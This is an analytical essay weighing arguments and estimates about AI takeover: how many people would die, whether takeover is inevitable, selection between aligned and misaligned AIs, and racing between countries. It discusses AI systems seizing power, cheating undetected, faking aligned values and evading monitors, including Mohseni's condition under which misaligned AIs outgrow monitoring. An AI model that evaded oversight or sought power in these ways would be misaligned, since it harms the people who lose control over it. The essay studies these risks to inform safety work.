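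These examples are good reasons to doubt that a slightly caring AI would give people a good future, but weaker reasons to expect everyone to die. Keeping people alive takes much less understanding of human values than making them flourish, and in several of the examples people survive in miserable conditions, which would be domination. The example in which the AI edits people is harder to classify. Soares doesn't count people as spared if the AI replaces them with an improved version, and Greenblatt also counts it as death if an AI turns somebody into a very different person without their consent.

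Growiec and Prettner work out how long people would survive if an AI's goals were wrong in different ways. They assume that the AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, that it makes the important decisions, and that no one can interfere.

| What goes wrong | How long people survive |
|---|---|
| The AI doesn't care about people | They die at once |
| Its goal leaves out something they need, such as fresh water | Until it has the technology to stop providing it |
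| Its goal includes something deadly, such as an irresistible drug | Until it can make it, or is rich enough to want it |
| Side effects of growth build up and it doesn't correct them | The risk rises every year, and they die out eventually |
| The AI stops working | Possibly for good, if they can rebuild without it |

Death is immediate in the top row because the AI is assumed to no longer need human workers. An AI that took over while it still needed them would have a reason to delay killing them.

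In the fourth row, the yearly risk of extinction is ε × log *C*, where *C* is consumption and ε sets how dangerous growth is. If *C* starts at 1 and ε is 0.001, people have an even chance of surviving for about 74 years when consumption grows by 25 per cent a year, and for about 235 years when it grows by 2.5 per cent. An AI that made everybody rich quickly could therefore bring about extinction sooner than one that raised consumption slowly, even if it was meant to help people.

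Growiec and Prettner combine the possibilities in one formula:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the chance that people build such an AI, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ that an AI whose goals start out right can't correct them when circumstances change. With values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is about 18 per cent, and nearly a third of that comes from AIs that start with good goals. But "doom" includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so the formula doesn't give the chance that people die.

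The main question is how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. The answer depends almost entirely on how much people gain from being richer. One version of the model uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare has no upper limit. The more cautious version uses 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so welfare can never exceed 1. The results below assume growth of 20 per cent a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75 per cent without one, and a planner who values each year about 1 per cent less than the one before.

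| | Logarithmic | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction is acceptable if it comes after | 104 years | 1,191 years |
| Acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 59% | 0.0007% |

Growiec and Prettner consider the cautious version more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, the acceptable risk of 0.0007 per cent implies that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life in the model is worth nothing. At that level of consumption, people in the model already have 99.998 per cent of the highest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. If they consumed 50 times as much as the level at which life is worth nothing, the acceptable risk would be about 0.6 per cent, which is nearly a thousand times higher but still low enough to support the conclusion.

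### How many would die

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't intervene soon and forcefully. That figure already accounts for the possibility that a superintelligent AI never takes over. Christiano and Greenblatt's estimates assume a takeover, so the disagreement is even larger than the numbers suggest. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that billions die. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

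Greenblatt estimates an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because somebody else would reward it, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough. That gives a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that people survive the AI's industrial expansion. Greenblatt raises this to 75 per cent because the AI might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand fast. In the other 25 per cent of cases a large part of humanity dies, and in 15 per cent everybody does.

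The remaining risk of extinction comes from the takeover itself, which adds about 5 percentage points, and from AIs that want to kill or transform people, which add about 4. The total risk is roughly 25 per cent. If humanity survives, Greenblatt still expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected death toll across both outcomes is about half of all people.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and has revised the estimates before. An earlier comment by Greenblatt on Soares's essay gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. Greenblatt later lowered this to about 20 per cent.

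Most of the dispute is over the 85 per cent. A reader of Greenblatt's notes, who shared many of the same intuitions, put the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that if developers had made an AI care about humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Replacing 85 per cent with 12 in the same multiplication gives people about a 10 per cent chance of surviving the AI's expansion, which is close to MIRI's view.

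There is little evidence for either number. Christiano relies on the fact that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has studied, care at least slightly about many things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this may be peculiar to humans, a result of peer pressure and tribal life. AI systems learn from human writing, which should make them more like humans than an AI designed from scratch would be. But the outcome depends on how an AI behaves once it no longer needs anyone's approval, and no AI has been in that position.

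Greenblatt doubts that the chance of mass death should change what people do, since a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived. Soares says he hasn't thought about the question in depth because he cares mainly about the long-run future of the universe, which people would lose either way. Another participant in the discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. The participant argued that people should be told if their chance of death is closer to 50 per cent than to 99, and compared overstating it to climate campaigners saying that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone.

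## Whether the outcome is inevitable

People make three arguments that AI takeover is inevitable. Some think a capable enough AI is bound to win. Some think competition will favour whichever AIs take the most for themselves. Others think nobody can stop people from building such AIs.

### Whether a capable enough AI must win

If "capable enough" means able to overcome any resistance, a capable enough AI wins by definition, but that doesn't show whether anybody will build one. If it means something testable, such as outperforming every expert at every task, domination or mass destruction would still require the AI to want more resources, get them, outgrow everyone else, override human resistance, and then rule people or kill them, without anybody preventing it.

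If each of these six steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of all six, you would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of each one.

But this arithmetic can also make likely events look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and got about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake *the multiple stage fallacy*. An explanation of the fallacy suggests that Silver judged the later stages by what he already believed. He should have imagined what he would believe once Trump had won the earlier ones.

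Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of the six steps has a 99 per cent chance of happening; if not, each has a 61 per cent chance. The overall chance of each step is then 80 per cent. Multiplying the six chances together gives 26 per cent, but the chance that all six steps happen is about 50 per cent, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control and makes the next more likely. After five steps have happened, the sixth has a 96 per cent chance.

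Additional routes to takeover also raise its overall probability. An AI that wins by hacking or persuasion can skip getting rich, which leaves five steps, and at 80 per cent each their combined probability is 33 per cent. People could hand over control gradually without any AI seeking it. If two independent routes each had a 26 per cent chance of leading to takeover, the chance that at least one would do so is 45 per cent.

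*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses a blogger of this fallacy for multiplying the probabilities of five stages and getting a reassuringly low number. Splitting an argument into stages isn't wrong in itself, though, since people also make mistakes by forgetting to multiply at all. Even if the six steps are closely correlated, the chance of all six can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

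### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about what happens by 2070, and the probability given to each assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
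| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everybody has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising the two 40 per cent figures to 60 more than doubles it, to 12 per cent, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right. A reader in 2026 who regards the first two premises as practically settled gets about 10 per cent by multiplying the other four probabilities.

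Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He had already warned that people may treat such premises as less correlated than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the estimate. He calls his figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

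He also has reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it. It is hard to know how much to adjust for either. Still, the calculation doesn't come close to showing that the outcome is inevitable, and the figure covers any permanent loss of power, not just extinction.

### How far intelligence leads to power

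Grace questions the link between intelligence and power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to what millions of other people have worked out and shared. So an AI twice as clever as any human could buy somewhat more of the technology everybody else uses, but it wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

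This objection works well against stories in which one slightly superhuman AI outwits the world, but less well against the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky describes. Grace accepts that the amount of thinking matters, and that although AIs with slightly more combined capability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

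She also notes that clever people don't run the world. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is an advantage but far from domination. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and an AI may have none of them. These comparisons are less reassuring than they look, because a clever person can't make a million copies of himself or work without sleep.

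One of Grace's hopeful scenarios from 2022 has not held up, because companies now sell agents that finish long software jobs. She imagined that demand might mostly be for systems that transform an input in a known way, such as turning a description into a picture, and that companies would have little trouble avoiding agents. Another of her scenarios has held up better, in which AIs try to make a company profitable roughly as an ordinary manager would, without considering every possible means. The agent that refused to accept websites' terms on behalf of its business behaved a bit like this, although the one that made up a date of birth didn't.

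Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do. If they learn human values as well as they learn faces, their mistakes may be tolerable. She accepts that this argument fails if an AI only pretends to have the values its developers want, a pretence that, unlike a missing nose, wouldn't be visible in its output.

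Grace objects that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, they can do far more than any individual, and more power would help them. By this reasoning they should have destroyed the world, but they haven't. An obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go home. Grace says the argument then has to mention this difference. Once it does, the conclusion depends on how far AI has replaced those people, because a company run entirely by AI would lose the protection they provide.

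Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### The estimates people gave in 2026

Such estimates became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected the figures below.

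| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (in 2025) | 25% | Things going very badly |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", loosely defined |

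Only Yampolskiy's figure amounts to inevitability. If takeover required all six steps, each would need a chance of about 99.998 per cent to reach that figure. Everybody else in the table thinks that disaster probably won't happen, but a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be enough to ground any aircraft. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, calls every such estimate a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

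Hinton, who gives one of these probabilities himself, has said that people who do so are only reporting a gut feeling. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence to base them on. Agreement among experts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share the same intuitions and have read the same books.

Paul Christiano's warning is more useful because it includes a condition. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. According to Axios, he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, his depends almost entirely on whether that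 condition is met.

### Whether competition favours AIs that take more

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even if no particular AI is certain to win, selection could keep producing new ones that might. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, takes his view to be that uncooperative AIs will probably spread better than cooperative ones. An AI that leaves fewer resources for people can use more of them to spread. Even if nobody wants this result, selection can occur as long as AIs differ from each other, pass on their differences to copies or successors, and spread at different rates.

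Mohseni works out when this would happen. Suppose that aligned AIs leave people a share *h* of resources, misaligned AIs leave them nothing, and both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs then spread if

σ*q* < *h*

Suppose that in each round of growth, aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people, while monitors catch one misaligned AI in ten and take half of what it has. Misaligned AIs then lose 5 per cent on average (0.5 × 0.1) and aligned ones lose 10 per cent, so the misaligned ones slowly spread. If they start as 1 per cent of the population, they need about 85 rounds to become half of it. If monitors caught one in five, the two kinds would grow equally fast, and with any better detection the misaligned ones would die out.

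Misaligned AIs are easier to stop if supporting people takes few resources. When *h* is 0.01, even the weak penalty in the example is five times as large as necessary. The more of their wealth AIs share with people, the more protection they need from selfish rivals.

Misaligned AIs are harder to stop if other AIs do the monitoring. Suppose that only aligned monitors report what they find, so that detection falls as misaligned AIs become more common. There is then a tipping point at

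*z* = 1 − *h* / (σ*q*₀)

where *z* is the misaligned share of the population and *q*₀ is the chance of detection when all the monitors are aligned. If *h* is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and *q*₀ is 0.4, the tipping point is one half. Below it, misaligned AIs die out, and above it they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

One generous AI can't solve this alone. In another of Mohseni's results, AIs that all care somewhat about people each benefit when the others provide for human welfare, so each has a reason to leave that to the others. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the share left to people falls to what they need to be as well off as before AI, or lower.

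The weak point is the assumption that AIs grow in proportion to what they keep. At present a model spreads because customers pay for it and its developer trains a successor. A model that openly kept its customers' money would lose those customers, so selection favours AIs that please people. These can include AIs that cheat without getting caught as well as aligned ones. Mohseni counts lost customers and retired models as penalties, so developers can raise σ and *q* through ordinary commercial decisions. The growth assumption would fit better if AIs owned property and paid for their own copies.

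EleutherAI modelled a similar contest in 2026 and reached a less one-sided result. Its model covers the AI work that goes into building the next AI. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, uncooperative work makes those systems harder to oversee, and both kinds tend to reproduce themselves. In the central estimate, neither kind has an advantage in reproducing itself, partly because new training methods inherit a lot from old ones and partly because cooperative AIs can copy whatever strategy works for uncooperative ones.

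Even so, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, well above the model's 10 per cent threshold for high risk, because cooperative developers accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour (leakage). In a simplified version with invented rates, 5 per cent of cooperative work leaks in each generation and people correct 15 per cent of uncooperative work. The two flows balance when a quarter of all work is uncooperative. In the full model, correction also depends on help from cooperative AIs, so the uncooperative share can rise quickly once those AIs become scarce.

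The model's central result is close to safety. The share would fall just below 10 per cent if leakage were half as high, if uncooperative systems reproduced about 30 per cent less effectively, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. With more leakage, or with uncooperative AIs that find much better ways to spread, the outcome moves towards takeover. People don't hand over control at any single moment. In the model's median failure, uncooperative behaviour passes 20 per cent about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do.

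The model counts behaviour task by task, so a quarter of work being uncooperative doesn't mean that a quarter of AIs are plotting. It also treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a small part of misbehaviour does, the uncooperative share stays small. Competition favours AIs that take more, but its effect depends on how much people spend on catching them. Competition therefore makes takeover inevitable only if people can't or won't pay for that detection.

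### Whether anybody can stop it

The boldest statement that people have no choice is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way.

Their main evidence is that inventors keep making the same discoveries independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations converge too. In Mexico, Cortés found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, though the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years.

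They accept that the United States nearly ended the growth of nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home in the early nineteenth century, and American limits on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. They treat human cloning as a special case because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that replaces workers would give one quickly, so any country that refused it would fall far behind.

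Luke Drago, who co-wrote the work on the intelligence curse, answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and that the Romans made excellent concrete, but then nobody could make it for many centuries. He also thinks the theory has become impossible to refute. If people forgo a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that people haven't built it yet.

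Drago's best example is renewable energy, which for a long time couldn't compete with coal. Governments and investors funded it until it could. He wants similar support for AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. The example shows that people can steer technology, but solar panels succeeded by becoming cheap. AI that assists people would have to compete with AI that needs no people, and Barnett and colleagues point out that a company can send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without hiring anyone. Drago agrees that the time to act is while ordinary people still have money to spend on tools that assist them.

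Barnett and colleagues may well be right that somebody will eventually build AI that can do every job, but that is a much weaker claim than that AI will rule people or kill them. They think full automation will be wonderful, and they give no argument that people would lose control. They also concede that barriers can delay a technology. Delay may be most of what safety requires, because AI built after researchers have learned to align it could lead to a very different future from the same AI built ten years earlier.

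Nuclear weapons show that the worst outcome of a technology can be avoided even if its invention can't be stopped. Several countries built them, as the theory predicts, but only nine have them now, South Africa dismantled its own, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The precedent is imperfect, since a bomb doesn't copy itself or look for ways around its guards.

### Whether rivals have to race

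Governments and companies often say that they can't slow down because a rival would get ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this as a game between two countries and argue that racing isn't in either one's interest. The table shows their revised payoffs for one country. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
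|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Also doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other country does. In the second, a mutual race is worth less because speed makes accidents, preventive war and misuse more likely. If racing makes AI improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation. In the third, winning is worth less. A country far ahead might dominate the others, but one only slightly ahead might not, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

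Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in every case. If the other country holds back, racing and restraint both give 3. If it races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a cautious government looking only at these numbers would still race.

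Their conclusion depends on one of two further points, and they raise both. The first is that a mutual race could end in extinction, which is worse than losing. If a mutual race were worth −1, restraint would never be the worse choice. The second is that each country's decision affects the other's. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if you do. Racing is then worth 3 − 2 × 0.9, or 1.2. If the rival's chance of racing is *s* when you hold back, restraint is worth 3 − 3*s*. Restraint is therefore the better choice if it lowers the rival's chance of racing from 90 per cent to below 60 per cent.

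Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest two ways to reduce that chance. The first is for countries to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, an idea Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction. This might delay superintelligence, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war, and better algorithms would eventually let people train powerful AI without huge data centres that others could attack. The second way, which they prefer, is to make agreements that each side can check and enforce. Rivals managed some of this during the Cold War, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such a deal over AGI.

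Believing that a race is inevitable can also cause one. If racing alone were worth only 2, each country would do best by copying the other. It would race if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to race, and hold back if it thought the chance was lower. Two countries with the same technology and interests could then race or stay at peace depending only on what each expected the other to do. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a true race to AGI hadn't started, and worried that talk of one might start it.

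### Racing and restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its AI became too dangerous, a decision critics cited in November, The Next Web reported. The decision fits the market argument quite well. A promise to pause alone is the hardest kind to keep, because the company bears the whole loss while its rivals carry on. The decision is weaker evidence about a joint pause, which would remove that disadvantage.

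In September, rival AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters, six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Mohseni's condition depends on the chance that somebody catches a misaligned model, and auditors could raise that chance. But the commitments are voluntary, and agreeing to safety teams and auditors doesn't require anyone to slow down.

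The clearest act of restraint came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. This shows that fierce competitors can give up publicity when they share an obvious danger. But the episode also supports Barnett and colleagues, because the two companies made their discoveries separately. The companies also limited only what they published. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research, but their statement announced no pause.

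In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, called on the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. Common Dreams reports that he thinks a good future probably requires companies to leave their "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

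Fithian's criticism is fair, since a company that calls for a different path while staying on the old one gives its rivals no reason to change. Wang's point about inevitability still matters, because the belief affects what people do. An engineer who thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway has less reason to turn down a job building it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe their own theory. That is a little unfair, because they say people can still choose the speed. But if the speed depends on who accepts these jobs, then engineers' choices also affect how much time is left to make AI safe.
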